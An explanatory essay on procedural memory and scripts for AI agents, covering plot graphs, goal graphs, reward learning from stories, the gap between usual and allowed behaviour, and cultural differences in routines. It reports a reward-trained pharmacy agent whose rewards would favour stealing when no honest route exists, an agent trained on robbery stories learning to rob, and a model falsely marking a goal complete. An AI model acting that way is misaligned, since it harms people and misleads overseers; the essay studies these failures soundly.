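An agent can also draw on procedures from earlier tasks. *Memp* (Fang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) stored records of successful tasks, short scripts summarizing them, or both, and gave them to the agent before each new task. On simulated household chores, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 42 to 56 percent with scripts alone, 74 percent with full records and 78 percent with both. With both, it also needed about 15 steps instead of 24.

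Travel planning went less well. With both kinds of memory, GPT-4o made plans that showed more common sense, but its score for meeting a request's hard constraints fell from 12.9 to 9.8 percent. With scripts alone, it fell to 5.5 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score also fell, but Qwen2.5-72B's rose when it had both kinds of memory. These are old models, and the scores don't show why two of them did worse. Perhaps a record of what worked for earlier travellers makes a model attend less to what the current traveller asked for.

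A stored procedure is useful only if the agent can find it. Cleaning an apple and putting it in a cabinet takes the same steps as cleaning a salt shaker and putting it in a drawer, but the descriptions name different objects. *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents* (Krishnan, 2025) compared six ways of searching stored household tasks. When the new task involved unfamiliar objects, five of them lost between 28.9 and 42.5 percent of their score. The sixth searched summaries that left out the objects, with steps such as "heat item", and lost only 11 percent. The test used 36 tasks, a small number, and its automatic judge agreed only weakly with people. But the result makes sense, and Schank and Abelson's scripts used general roles for the same reason.

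*Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (Leung, Shen and Ye, 2026) makes a more general case for graphs that people can read. In its goal graphs, an arrow means that one goal is a prerequisite for another. To make a diamond axe in the game Minecraft, for example, a player needs diamonds, mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe, and making the pickaxe requires iron. A language model built the graph from 514 wiki pages and 859 recipe files. With this graph, an agent based on Llama 3.2-Vision succeeded in 66.1 percent of its attempts at the diamond tasks, while every other method in the comparison failed every time with that model. An agent based on Gemma 3 succeeded in 31.7 percent of its attempts with the graph.

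All of this evidence comes from one game. Leung and colleagues argue that the approach should also suit medicine and software, but they report no tests in either field. Their arrows also have a stronger meaning than Li's, because they mean that nobody can reach the second goal without the first. Minecraft's recipe files list such requirements exactly, but there is no such file for a pharmacy.

### Choosing between a graph and a model

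A language model covers far more situations than any collection of plot graphs. Li gathered stories about nine situations, while a model will attempt any situation a user can describe, including one that combines two routines. Asking a model costs very little, and nobody has to list the characters first. For a program that only needs to guess what a story left out, a separate plot graph is probably no longer worth building.

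A graph is easier to check than a language model. Anyone can look up whether the pharmacist's explanation has to come before the payment, and read the stories that support that order. Nobody can read a model's weights this way. A user can ask the model about a step, but a model that lists the step when asked may still leave it out of a procedure.

An agent that follows a graph isn't fully open to inspection either, because a language model usually decides whether each goal has been met. If the model wrongly marks the payment as complete, the record will show no error. Leung and colleagues consider this the most dangerous kind of failure for such a system, and suggest asking for evidence from outside the model when the stakes are high. In the pharmacy example, a receipt could provide that evidence.

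Correcting a graph is also simpler. Someone can delete a bad arrow and leave the rest alone, whereas retraining a model to fix one mistake may change its other answers. The user can put the correction in the prompt instead, but then has to include it every time, and the model may not follow it. A program can enforce a graph by rejecting any action whose prerequisites haven't been met. This strictness is a weakness when the graph is wrong or the situation is unusual, such as when a pharmacy takes payment first. A model could adapt in these cases.

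For routines in which mistakes have serious consequences, it makes sense to have a model draft the graph and people correct it. This removes much of the tedious work that kept Mueller's collection small. But a model that makes mistakes about order will also make them in the draft, so people need to check it carefully. They also need to decide what the arrows mean. A graph of physical prerequisites alone would allow a customer to leave a pharmacy without paying. Somebody would have to add that the customer owes money, as the Yale programmers did for SAM.

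## Telling what is usual from what is allowed

Li expected the stories to supply rules of this kind. Li and colleagues also hold that scripts capture social and cultural norms. For example, they say a program that writes a love story should be able to determine when it is okay for a boy to hold a girl's hand or try to kiss her.

This is a reasonable hope, since most people behave acceptably in most routine situations and a newcomer who copies them will rarely offend anyone. Someone visiting a pharmacy for the first time mainly needs to know what customers do there. Li's work began with a plan for software to help autistic children practise everyday situations, and Li suggests using the same method to prepare people for a job interview in Japan or for local customs in Samoa.

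The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues in *The Grammar of Society* (2006) that norms are embedded in scripts. In her account, recognizing a situation as a restaurant meal brings to mind the restaurant script, along with beliefs about how customers and waiters ought to treat each other. This argument gives some theoretical support for looking for norms in scripts.

Riedl (2016), in *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, proposes that machines learn values from stories, because humanity has no user manual that we could scan into a computer. People seldom state their values, but characters act on them, whether they are eating at a restaurant or saving the world. Riedl suggests treating characters' actions as demonstrations of appropriate behaviour, and expects agents that act on social values to avoid harming or inconveniencing people whenever possible.

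### The agent that pays for its medicine

*Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, a 2016 paper by Riedl and Harrison, illustrates the argument with a robot that has to pick up a prescription as quickly as possible. Georgia Tech's news release of the same title lists three options: rob the pharmacy, deal politely with the pharmacist, or wait in line. Robbery is the fastest and cheapest, so a robot rewarded only for getting the medicine will learn to rob. If it is also rewarded for following the steps in stories about pharmacies, it will learn to wait and pay.

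Harrison and Riedl tried this in *Towards Learning From Stories* (2016), using a simple virtual world with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent had to bring home a drug, preferably a strong one that required money and a prescription. A weaker drug required only money. The agent could also steal. Each medical examination had a one in four chance of failing. After 200,000 practice runs, the agent went to the clinic for a prescription, withdrew money from the bank, bought the strong drug and went home. If the first examination failed, it saw the doctor after going to the bank, and if that failed too, it bought the weaker drug. It didn't steal in any of these cases.

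Harrison and Riedl drew the plot graph themselves, and none of the 213 stories it allows includes a theft. Riedl had collected pharmacy stories from a crowd, as Discover magazine reports, but this experiment didn't use them. The experiment therefore shows only that an agent can follow a graph of acceptable behaviour, and doesn't show that a crowd's stories will produce one. The pharmacy stories probably would, since few people asked to describe an ordinary trip to the pharmacy would write about stealing.

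The agent didn't learn that theft is wrong, either. It earned up to 10 points for each step that moved the story forward, with fewer points for steps that appear in fewer stories, and lost 1 point for anything else. Stealing the drug therefore carried the same penalty as taking a step to the left. The agent paid for the drug because the honest route earned more points. In a comment quoted in a LessWrong post about the paper, Riedl says the system hasn't learned the lesson "do not steal" and "simply prefers to not steal".

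Such a preference may not prevent theft when the agent has no honest way to get a drug. Harrison and Riedl included the weaker drug because an agent without a prescription would otherwise have had to steal to finish. Suppose the pharmacy had sold only the strong drug and both examinations had failed. A customer who thinks theft is wrong would go home with nothing, but the agent would have kept losing points until it brought home a drug, so its rewards would have favored stealing one.

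### What people do and what they approve of

Bicchieri's theory, which distinguishes two kinds of expectation, also explains what the agent lacks. An empirical expectation is a belief about what other people will do, for example that they will wait in line. A normative expectation is a belief about what other people think one should do, for example that they think one should wait in line too.

According to Bicchieri, a rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know it and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must expect enough others to follow it, and believe enough others think they should follow it and may be willing to punish them if they don't.

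Nearly everyone in the street may carry an umbrella when it rains, but this isn't a social norm in this sense, because they do it to stay dry and would continue if everyone else stopped. By contrast, many people waiting in line would push ahead if others did so and nobody minded. Both behaviors would appear in stories in the same way.

Social psychologists make a similar distinction. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (1990), Robert Cialdini, Raymond Reno and Carl Kallgren call what most people do a descriptive norm and what most people approve or disapprove of an injunctive norm. The two can conflict. Cialdini and colleagues later tested signs in Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, where visitors were stealing fossilized wood. One sign said that many past visitors had taken wood and changed the state of the forest. Another asked visitors not to take any. In *Crafting Normative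 Messages to Protect the Environment* (2003), Cialdini reports that visitors stole about 8 percent of the marked pieces of wood with the first sign and less than 2 percent with the second. The first sign presented theft as a problem but also told visitors it was common.

In *Do the Right Thing: But Only if Others Do So* (2009), Bicchieri and Erte Xiao had people divide money between themselves and a stranger. When what others did conflicted with what others thought was right, people followed what others did. So an agent that copies the usual behaviour isn't especially inhuman. But the people in the experiment also had information about what others thought was right, while a program that learns only how often people do things has no such information to weigh against those frequencies.

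### How Scheherazade measures typicality

In 2012, Li and colleagues proposed several measures of typicality, all based on frequencies in the stories. These include how often an event occurs, how often two events occur in a given order, how often one directly follows the other, and how often both appear in the same story. They wanted to control how surprising a generated story would be. One way to make a story more interesting is to add an unlikely event, such as a kiss, which occurs in about 10 percent of the movie date stories.

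For the dissertation, Li developed a measure called EventRank, based on the PageRank algorithm that Google's founders devised to rank web pages. Imagine somebody who wanders around a plot graph forever. Most of the time, the wanderer follows a random arrow from the current event to another. Now and then the wanderer jumps instead, usually to an event that many stories mention. From an ending, the wanderer can return to a beginning. The typicality of an event is the share of time that the wanderer spends there. In symbols, the list of typicality scores *x* satisfies:

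*x* = λ*Ax* + (1 − λ)*Bx*

*A* contains the probability of following each arrow, and *B* the probability of each jump. For the bank robbery, Li set λ to 0.7, so the wanderer follows an arrow 70 percent of the time. Li also made jumps between mutually exclusive events less likely, so that alternatives lower each other's scores.

The small pharmacy graph with five events shows how this works. With invented counts from 60 stories, λ at 0.7 and no adjustment for exclusions, the scores are:

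| Event | Stories that mention it | Typicality |
|---|---|---|
| The pharmacist delivers the drugs | 60 | 0.307 |
| The customer pays cash | 20 | 0.137 |
| The customer swipes a card | 40 | 0.167 |
| The customer takes the change | 20 | 0.078 |
| The customer leaves | 60 | 0.310 |

Paying by card appears in twice as many stories as paying with cash, but it scores only about a fifth higher, because the wanderer is equally likely to follow either arrow after the delivery. If the 40 customers had hidden the drugs under their coats instead of swiping a card, every number in the table would be the same.

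Li reports the scores for the bank robbery on a scale where the median event scores 1. John approaching Sally scores highest, at 4.09, because many paths through the graph meet there. Waiting in line scores higher than pulling out a gun (1.57 versus 1.13), even though very few stories mention the wait.

Li then summarizes one generated robbery story using its five most typical events: John enters the bank, John approaches Sally, Sally collects money, Sally puts it in a bag, and John leaves. Li considers this mostly intelligible as a robbery summary and suggests that readers might infer the demand for money. But it describes an ordinary withdrawal just as well. Li's list of the least typical events includes Sally's scream, her tears and John pointing the gun at her.

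### Four combinations

An act can be usual or rare, and it can be allowed or wrong. All four combinations occur:

| | Allowed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | Paying for medicine | Driving slightly over the speed limit |
| Rare | Kissing on a movie date | Slapping one's date |

No frequency threshold can correctly classify kissing as allowed and speeding as not allowed, because any threshold low enough to allow kissing also allows speeding.

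The slap is missing from the 2012 movie graph because too few stories mention it. A threshold gave the right result here, but only by luck. The researchers had 38 stories at the time, so about four included a kiss. If four had included a slap and only one a kiss, the slap would have been more likely to get into the graph.

With the robbery scores, a threshold at the median would allow John to hand over the note (1.04), pull out the gun (1.13) and demand money (1.37). It would also forbid him to open the bank's door (0.93) and Sally to call the police (0.76).

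"Allowed" also covers what people may do and what they must do, and frequency doesn't separate these either. Perhaps most couples at the cinema buy popcorn, but nobody has to. Stories about the cinema hardly ever mention helping a stranger who has collapsed in the aisle, because this rarely happens. But most of us would think badly of someone who stepped over the stranger to reach a seat.

The program sometimes treats welcome and unwelcome touching as the same event, so it loses the difference before it counts anything. Workers wrote colourful sentences for the event in which John puts his arm around Sally. One is "John tried to put his arms around Sally, but she dodged him." In another, she moves closer to him. In the generated story that uses the first sentence, John later hugs Sally and she holds his hand, as if she had never dodged him. To work out when it is okay to touch someone, a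 program has to take into account how the other person responds.

The program's one measure of good and bad is a dictionary of positive and negative words, which helps it tell a story in a cheerful or gloomy tone. But these word scores are a poor guide to right and wrong. "Restroom" scores −2.62, much lower than "robbery" at −0.99 or "prison" at −0.94, and "nacho" is one of the most positive words. The program can also describe a robbery in a positive tone, as in "John pulled out the gun, still smiling."

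### Scripts for a crime and an affair

Li's method represents a crime the same way as any other routine. The bank robbery graph has the same kinds of events, arrows and dashed lines as the movie date graph. The program also grouped sentences about robbing a bank more accurately than sentences about buying medicine.

The same goes for the stories in which a wife catches her husband having an affair. The dissertation doesn't print a graph for these stories, but the method has no special link for betrayal, so an arrow from the affair to its discovery would look the same as one from the prescription to the pills.

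In *Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl trained an agent on the 60 robbery stories with much the same reward method that had kept the pharmacy agent from stealing, and it learned to rob the bank. They call the learned plots a space of acceptable behaviour, the same term they use for buying medicine. They mean behaviour that fits the scenario, which is a sensible goal for a video game character.

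Harrison and Riedl also trained an agent without stories, rewarding it for reaching any ending. In the result, the police arrived immediately and arrested John before he got the money. A bank would probably prefer this outcome, but they counted it as inconsistent with the stories because it skipped all the earlier events.

One answer is to choose better stories, but whoever chooses them needs the knowledge of right and wrong that Riedl hoped to get from the stories. According to Georgia Tech, the agent gets rewards for acting like the protagonist instead of the antagonist. The protagonist of a bank robbery story is usually the robber, so somebody still has to decide which stories and characters the agent should copy.

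### Three reasons for the same arrow

Even in a harmless situation, one event may come before another out of physical need, out of habit or because of a rule. A movie date has all three:

| Usual order | Reason | What happens if someone tries to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| The film begins before it ends | Physical need | They can't |
| The couple buys drinks before finding seats | Habit | They have to get up again |
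| The couple shows tickets before entering the theater | Rule | An usher can object |

In one of Li's generated stories, the couple enters the theater, realizes they have no drinks, laughs and goes back to the snack bar. They have done nothing wrong. Entering without showing tickets would be just as easy, but the usher could rightly stop them. An agent in a hurry should be willing to sit down before buying drinks but not to sneak past the usher. If the graph uses the same kind of arrow for buying drinks before sitting down and showing tickets before entering, the agent has no reason to treat the two orders differently.

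Rules also differ in who can waive them. A pharmacist may let a regular customer pay tomorrow, because the money is owed to the pharmacy, but can't waive a law that requires a prescription. The order of steps can also have several reasons, since a pharmacist who checks the prescription first because of the law probably also does it out of habit.

To tell the three reasons apart, we would need to know whether somebody could do these things in the other order and, if so, whether anyone could rightly object. We can't learn either from the counts, because if all 60 stories have the same order, the confidence is almost exactly 1, whatever the reason.

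### Two towns with the same stories

In two imaginary towns, Northtown and Southtown, pharmacy visits go exactly the same way. Customers wait in line, hand over their prescriptions, pay and leave. In Northtown, people think pushing ahead is rude. In Southtown, customers wait only because the corridor to the counter is narrow, and nobody would mind if someone squeezed past. Sixty people in each town describe a typical visit, and the two sets of stories are identical.

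Scheherazade would build the same graph for both towns, because it learns only from the stories. The towns have different norms, so the graph can't show which norm holds in which town, and more stories of the same kind wouldn't help. A language model might guess that pushing ahead is rude, because it is rude in many places, but it would then be wrong about Southtown.

People in the two towns might not tell the same stories. In Northtown, somebody will push ahead sooner or later, and people will talk about the complaint and the apology. In Southtown, there would be nothing to tell. Riedl points out that people often tell stories about something unexpected in an otherwise typical situation, and that a listener can infer from these stories what normally happens.

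This reply works well for stories in general but is much weaker for the ones Li collected. In an early attempt to collect stories about movie dates, one worker wrote about a friend of John's who insisted on sitting with the couple and disrupted their date. Li later told workers to write only about the most typical or mundane events. This made sense for learning the usual course of a date, but it also discouraged the stories most likely to show what people resent. Unexpected events also aren't always wrong. A story about a flat tyre implies that tyres usually have air, but not that the driver has broken a rule.

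In one robbery story that Harrison and Riedl print, the police arrest John and he is later convicted. The arrest has a typicality of 1.76, higher than the 1.28 for John driving away. Readers will conclude that John did something wrong, but in the graph the arrest is just one way for the story to end. To use it as evidence of wrongdoing, a program would have to know that the police arrest people for breaking the law, and that they sometimes arrest the wrong person. An apology is also uncertain evidence, because people apologize for accidents too.

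Such evidence is also easily lost. To train their robber agent, Harrison and Riedl used a program to match events in the stories to actions in the virtual bank by comparing their wording. At the strictest setting, the program found no match for anything the police did, and the agent learned a robbery without police.

Another reply is that people don't think of "typical" behaviour in purely statistical terms. For *Normality: Part Descriptive, Part Prescriptive* (2017), Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe asked people for the average, ideal or normal amount of things such as television watched in a day. The normal amount tended to fall between the average and the ideal. If workers think about a typical pharmacy visit in the same way, they will leave out some of the rudeness they have seen, and their stories will partly reflect what they approve of.

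An agent that learned from such stories might behave slightly better than the average customer. But the mixture makes the stories harder to interpret. Suppose the customer thanks the pharmacist in 50 of 60 stories. Perhaps that many customers really do, or perhaps only half do and the writers think the rest should. We can't tell which from the count alone. The workers also wrote about a robbery because Li asked for one, so the mixture wouldn't stop an agent from copying it.

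### Asking people what is acceptable

A more direct approach is to ask people about the norms. Using Bicchieri's distinction, a researcher could ask three questions about each event in a pharmacy graph:

- How many customers out of ten do this?
- Should a customer do this?
- How many people out of ten would say that a customer should?

People in Northtown and Southtown would give the same answer to the first question about waiting in line, but different answers to the others. With three questions about each of the 58 events and ten people answering each question, the researcher would need 1,740 answers, which is manageable because each takes only a few seconds. The questions would also have to cover acts that no story mentions, such as stealing the drugs. A language model could suggest some.

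People asked to rate how acceptable an act is may give answers that make them look good. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, dealt with this by paying people if their rating matched the most common one in the group. The payment gives people a reason to report what they think others approve of, instead of what they would like to be seen approving of.

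*NormBank* (2023), by Caleb Ziems, Jane Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, is a collection of about 155,000 norms for particular situations. Each entry describes a behaviour, its setting and circumstances such as the person's role, and labels it as expected, merely acceptable or unacceptable. A small change in circumstances can reverse the judgement. For example, a customer is allowed to eat in a restaurant's dining room, but a waiter on duty probably isn't.

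A collection like this can include rare acts, and even acts that nobody would think to put in a story, so it could supply much of what is missing from a plot graph. But the label "expected" can blur Bicchieri's two kinds of expectation. We expect customers to pay for their medicine and to take their change, but only paying is an obligation. Judgements about single acts also don't establish their order, so a researcher would still have to ask whether the customer must pay before leaving.

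Some stories come with right and wrong already labelled. *Learning Norms from Stories* (2020), by Md Sultan Al Nahian, Spencer Frazier and colleagues including Riedl and Harrison, uses the American children's comic strip *Goofus and Gallant*. The strip shows two boys in similar situations, with Gallant behaving well and Goofus badly. The researchers trained programs to tell the two kinds of behaviour apart. The strip is a better source for learning norms than typical stories, because its labels don't depend on how common bad behaviour is.

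### Whether language models keep the two apart

Language models learn from text that is full of complaints, apologies and advice, so they have much more evidence about norms than Scheherazade does. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), Pontus Strimling and colleagues had models predict how appropriate people would find the behaviour in 555 everyday scenarios. GPT-4.5 predicted the average human judgement more accurately than any of the human participants did. In a second study, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7 percent of participants. However, the models tended to make the same mistakes as one another. Both models are now old, so current ones may well do better.

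A model can therefore predict what people find acceptable, at least when asked to. This doesn't prove that it distinguishes what is acceptable from what is common, because the two usually go together. Shouting in a library is both rare and rude, so a model could get many such cases right from frequency alone. A harder test would focus on acts like speeding and kissing on a movie date, and have the model judge both how common each act is and whether it is acceptable.

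Some evidence suggests that models mix the two when asked for neither. Sarath Sivaprasad, Pramod Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, found that models' answers moved away from the statistical average and towards an ideal, much as people's ideas of a normal amount did in Bear and Knobe's study. The effect appeared in several areas, including public health and economics.

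If the same thing happens with routines, a model's stories about a pharmacy will have more polite customers than a real pharmacy does. That may help in training a polite robot, but not in preparing a new pharmacist for difficult customers. A researcher could ask the model to estimate how common each event is and, separately, whether people would approve of it, instead of asking for a typical visit. People could then check the answers, starting with the events that are common but disapproved of, because an agent that copies the usual behaviour will get those wrong.

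## Whose routine the script records

Northtown and Southtown had the same routine but different norms. Real groups often differ in the routine itself, so a learned script depends on who wrote the stories. Li and colleagues describe the events their system learns as the salient concepts "used by a society" to think about common situations, but they don't specify which society.

### Two weddings and a lunch line

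Some of the best evidence that scripts differ comes from experiments on reading. *Register, Cohesion, and Cross-Cultural Reading Comprehension* (Steffensen, 1981) summarizes one that Steffensen published in 1979 with Chitra Joag-dev and Richard Anderson. Adults from India and the United States read a letter about an Indian wedding and another about an American wedding. After each letter, they did another task to clear their short-term memory, then wrote the letter out again as closely as they could.

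Both groups read the letter about their own kind of wedding faster and recalled more of it correctly. They also added details that fitted the custom but weren't in the letter, much as Bower's students "remembered" missing steps. When they recalled the other letter, they made more errors that seriously changed what had happened. For example, the American bride wore her grandmother's wedding dress, which American readers recognized as a tradition, but one Indian reader recalled that the dress was too old and out of fashion.

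Reynolds, Taylor and colleagues (1981) point out in *Cultural Schemata and Reading Comprehension* that earlier experiments gave a familiar story and a foreign one to people from only one culture, so the foreign story may have been harder in itself. That can't explain the wedding results, because both groups read both letters and each group found a different letter easier.

Steffensen also describes a spoken version of the experiment, in which American and Aboriginal Australian women listened to two stories about illness and retold them. Again, each group remembered more of the story based on its own beliefs and distorted more of the other. This was true of the Aboriginal women even though their community often used the local nursing station and spoke poorly of traditional treatments. Regular contact with another group's routine apparently doesn't make it as familiar as one's own.

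Richard Harris, Lawrence Schoen and Deana Hensley studied more ordinary activities in *A Cross-Cultural Study of Story Memory* (1992). American and Mexican readers read stories about everyday routines that followed either American or Mexican customs. Both groups later tended to misremember the other culture's stories as more like their own. These errors seem to become more common with time. In an earlier experiment from the same research group, readers tried to fill in words missing from stories they had read. They got about as many right for unfamiliar routines as for familiar ones, but they put their own customs into the unfamiliar stories much more often after two days than after half an hour. A crowd worker who describes a routine seen once on holiday may well add their own customs too.

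Scripts can also differ within one country. Reynolds and colleagues gave 186 eighth-grade pupils in Illinois a letter in which two boys trade insults in a school lunch line. The researchers intended the exchange as "sounding", a contest of ritual insults played mainly by Black boys, in which the audience judges who is wittier. Black pupils were more likely to describe the incident as verbal play, and white pupils as a fight. The game is also called "the dozens", and the letter included the phrase "the dozens were flying". Steffensen reports that one white pupil recalled this as fists flying by the dozens.

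However, a pupil's background affected how likely each reading was but didn't determine it. Many of the Black pupils also read the incident as a fight, which the researchers attributed partly to confusing materials.

### Dinner in three countries

In 2006, Anacleto, Lieberman and colleagues, in *Can Common Sense uncover cultural differences in computer applications?*, compared everyday knowledge from Brazil, Mexico and the United States. Volunteers in each country had typed simple statements into a website, such as what people eat for lunch. The researchers concentrated on food because it came up often in the Brazilian collection. The most common answers included:

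| | Brazil | Mexico | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of lunch | 11:30 a.m. to 1 p.m. | 2 to 4 p.m. | Noon to 2 p.m. |
| Time of dinner | 6:30 to 8 p.m. | 8 to 9 p.m. | 6 to 7 p.m. |
| Breakfast | Bread | Tamales, eggs with hot sauce | Pancakes, bagels |
| Dinner | Rice and beans, soup, salad, sandwich | Tamales, quesadillas, coffee and cookies, bread with beans | Steak and eggs, baked chicken, clam chowder, mashed potatoes |

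An email program uses these answers to look for possible misunderstandings. When somebody writes a dinner invitation, the program points out that dinner is for Brazilians what lunch is for Mexicans.

Anacleto and colleagues wanted plausible answers, not a survey of what people eat, and they do not claim to have described a national culture. That caution is justified, since probably few Americans eat clam chowder on an ordinary evening. Volunteers probably named foods that seemed distinctive, which is another example of reporting bias. The comparison also leans towards English, because the researchers translated a small selection of the Brazilian statements into English and their program used a large general network as its standard. They acknowledge that this network has its own cultural bias.

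Scheherazade's plot graphs would leave out most of the differences in the table. They contain no clock times, and the system would probably group sentences about ordering tamales and ordering pancakes into the same event. This does no harm in a generated story, but a robot following the graph could book a business lunch in Mexico City for noon, which is two hours too early.

Answers can also differ by age within one country. Anacleto's later paper, *Recognizing Cultural Differences on Food*, compared younger and older Brazilians. Those aged 13 to 27 mostly gave single words, such as "rice" or "fish", while those over 60 described whole dishes, such as chicken with a spice dressing. Anacleto suggests that preferences become more detailed with age, but the older volunteers may just have had more time to type.

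### Who the writers are

Li's writers were anonymous workers on Mechanical Turk, so the best available description of them is of the platform's workers in general. Djellel Difallah, Elena Filatova and Panos Ipeirotis found in *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers* (2018) that about 75 percent of workers lived in the United States and 16 percent in India. In a 2016 survey of American workers on the platform, the Pew Research Center found that 51 percent had a college degree, compared with 36 percent of all employed adults in the country. Some 88 percent were under 50, compared with 66 percent of employed adults.

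These surveys are fairly close in time to Li's collections. A newer survey would be of limited use to anyone collecting stories today. Xu and Malkin suspected more than eight in ten of their Mechanical Turk participants of using a language model in 2025, and knowing an account holder's age and country is little help in understanding a story that a model wrote.

The task narrows the group further because workers have to write in English, which excludes many people in the United States and most people elsewhere. Checking the stories probably excludes more people. Li rejected stories that broke too many of the writing rules, and Regneri and colleagues discarded lists in broken English. Both had good technical reasons, but people writing in a second language are more likely to fail such checks and also more likely to know a different routine.

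Li also made several choices about the routine before the workers wrote anything. John and Sally go to the cinema on a date, so the couple is one man and one woman. A gay worker has to describe a date unlike their own. A worker whose cousin would normally come along as a chaperone has no character for the cousin. One worker did add a third person, but it was a friend who spoiled the date. Other assumptions came from the workers. In the movie graph, John drives to Sally's house and parks the car, which suits a suburb better than a city where people take the metro.

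In the bank robbery stories, John is the robber and Sally is the teller. In the affair stories, John cheats and Sally is the wife who finds out. Li assigned these roles, so a program that learned from the stories which sex commits robberies would be learning Li's choice of characters.

Assumptions like these are hard to notice for the people who hold them. Steffensen gives the example of Kingsley Amis's novel *Lucky Jim*, about a young history lecturer at an English university. British readers see a class conflict, which they recognize from details such as the lecturer's northern accent and the professor's taste in music. American readers tend to see a young academic trying to keep his job. This is an observation, not an experiment, but it suggests people can misread class even in a country whose language they share.

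### How a majority becomes a rule

Suppose 60 people write stories about a meal out, and in 54 of them the customer eats and then pays. In the other six the customer pays first, as at many Japanese noodle shops, where customers buy a ticket from a machine. If the program puts all 60 payments into one event, its confidence that eating comes before paying is almost exactly 1. At any reasonable threshold it will draw an arrow from eating to paying, and then it cannot generate a story in which the customer pays first, even though six of the original stories have that order.

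Six is a small minority, but the program would also rule out the order used by a much larger one. With 60 stories and a threshold of 0.7, it draws an arrow as soon as 33 writers agree on an order, so the opposite order stays legal only if at least 28 people write it. At a threshold of 0.5, the opposite order stays legal only if there is an exact tie. Even at 0.95, at least 24 people, or 40 percent of the writers, must write it.

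The fast-food graph kept both the walk-in and the drive-through routes. It helped that about half the writers described each route, and that the wording differed. Waiting in line and driving up to a window are different actions, so the program could make them two events and then recognize them as alternatives, whereas paying early and paying late are described in almost the same words.

The program would have been much more likely to preserve the six writers' routine if it had treated early and late payment as separate events. No story contains both, so the test for alternatives would give about 0.33, far above Li's threshold. The program can therefore preserve a minority's routine more easily if they do something different than if they do the usual things in a different order.

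Steps also disappear when too few writers mention them. Suppose the program needs at least four sentences to form an event, and only three of the 60 writers mention washing their hands at a basin before the meal. The program discards those three sentences as noise, along with any remarks about the weather.

Collecting more stories would raise the chance that at least four mention the basin. If one writer in 20 mentions it, that chance is 57 percent with 80 stories and 95 percent with about 153. But more stories won't help the script record the routine of customers who pay first, as long as they remain one in ten.

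The tests described earlier would probably not reveal either loss, because Li and Guzdial's team recruited their judges and players from Mechanical Turk too. People who always pay after eating are unlikely to notice that a script leaves out the option of paying first.

### Recording more than one routine

The simplest remedy is to ask the writers about themselves, such as where they live and how often they do the activity. A researcher could then check whether the six people who pay first have something in common. The writers would give up some anonymity, and the answers would be of little use for small groups, because a group that makes up 5 percent of the crowd will contribute only about three of 60 stories.

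Recruiting enough people from each group and building a separate graph for each would solve that problem. At Li's rates, 60 stories from each of five groups would cost $180 to $300 per situation. Dividing every group into three age bands would raise the cost to $540 to $900, and somebody would still have to check all 900 stories. Each graph would also have the original problem on a smaller scale, since the routine described by 54 Mexican writers can still outweigh a different one described by the other six in their group.

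For most countries, researchers would have to recruit outside Mechanical Turk and work with local people. Those people should also choose the situations and the cast, because a translated task keeps the assumptions of the original. A researcher who has never heard of sounding, for example, won't ask anyone to describe it. But local people writing for each other will leave out the steps an outsider most needs. Steffensen notes that the Indian wedding letter was brief about customs an Indian reader would already know. It therefore makes sense to ask for a story addressed to a foreign visitor.

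Scripts in several languages already exist. Lyu and colleagues collected how-to articles from wikiHow in 18 languages and trained programs to construct scripts from them. To check the results in six languages, they had one person per language correct 30 scripts. They scored the order of the steps on a scale where 1 means the editor kept the original order and 0 means no relation to it. For the method that picks steps from existing articles, Hindi scored 0.75, English 0.45 and Korean 0.10. Because each language had only one editor, a low score could reflect either a bad script or a strict editor. But in automatic tests, a program that writes scripts from scratch strongly tended to predict the text worse in languages with fewer articles.

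One way around the shortage is to train a program on English articles and use it for the other languages. When Lyu and colleagues tried this with one of their models, the average score for order rose from 0.08 to 0.26. This is sensible for procedures that work the same way everywhere, but it means using English articles to decide how a Thai routine should go. An article's language is also an uncertain guide to culture, because wikiHow has translated many of its articles from English, and an article in Portuguese could be about Brazil or Portugal.

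Labelling routines by culture also invites stereotypes. MIT Media Lab's *Finding Cultural Differences in Text* describes a system with a separate collection of commonsense knowledge for each culture. From an invitation to a party, it infers that guests might expect hip-hop dancing in an American context and salsa in a Mexican one. That could be a useful hint for somebody who has never been to either country, but a poor way to choose music for a particular Mexican guest, who may dislike salsa.

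Attaching routines to places instead of people would avoid much of this. Everyone who eats at the noodle shop buys a ticket first, whatever their nationality, so the graph only needs an event for finding a ticket machine at the door. A robot waiter could look for the machine without guessing where the customer comes from. Some routines, such as shaking hands, depend on the person, and in those cases the robot can wait to see whether the other person holds out a hand.

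### What language models know about other places

A language model has learned from text about far more places than a crowd of 60 could cover, but its knowledge is uneven. For *Global PIQA* (2025), Tyler Chang, Catherine Arnett and colleagues had 335 researchers from 65 countries write questions by hand in 116 language varieties. The model chooses the better of two answers about how something works or how to do it, so guessing scores 50 percent. More than half of the questions in the main part refer to local food, customs or traditions. The best models did well overall, but accuracy was up to 37 points lower in some languages with little written material.

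*CulturalBench* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu, Liwei Jiang and colleagues, has 1,696 questions about 45 regions, on topics from food to greetings. In the harder version, the model judges four answers separately and has to get all four right. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 61.5 percent, while people scored about 92 percent. The models had particular trouble with questions that have several right answers, such as which utensils Chinese people usually use, because they tended to choose only one. Scheherazade has a similar weakness and also leaves out the less common practice.

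Some routines can't be understood from the words people say. Under *taarof*, a system of ritual politeness in Iran, a taxi driver may wave away the fare, and the passenger is supposed to insist on paying. A model playing the passenger would seem polite by most standards if it thanked the driver and got out, but it would have left without paying. Nikta Gohari Sadr and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, tested five models on 450 role-played scenes. In scenes that called for taarof, the models were 40 to 48 percent less accurate than native speakers. They did better when the prompts were in Persian.

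All of these tests used models that are now old, and current ones would probably score higher.

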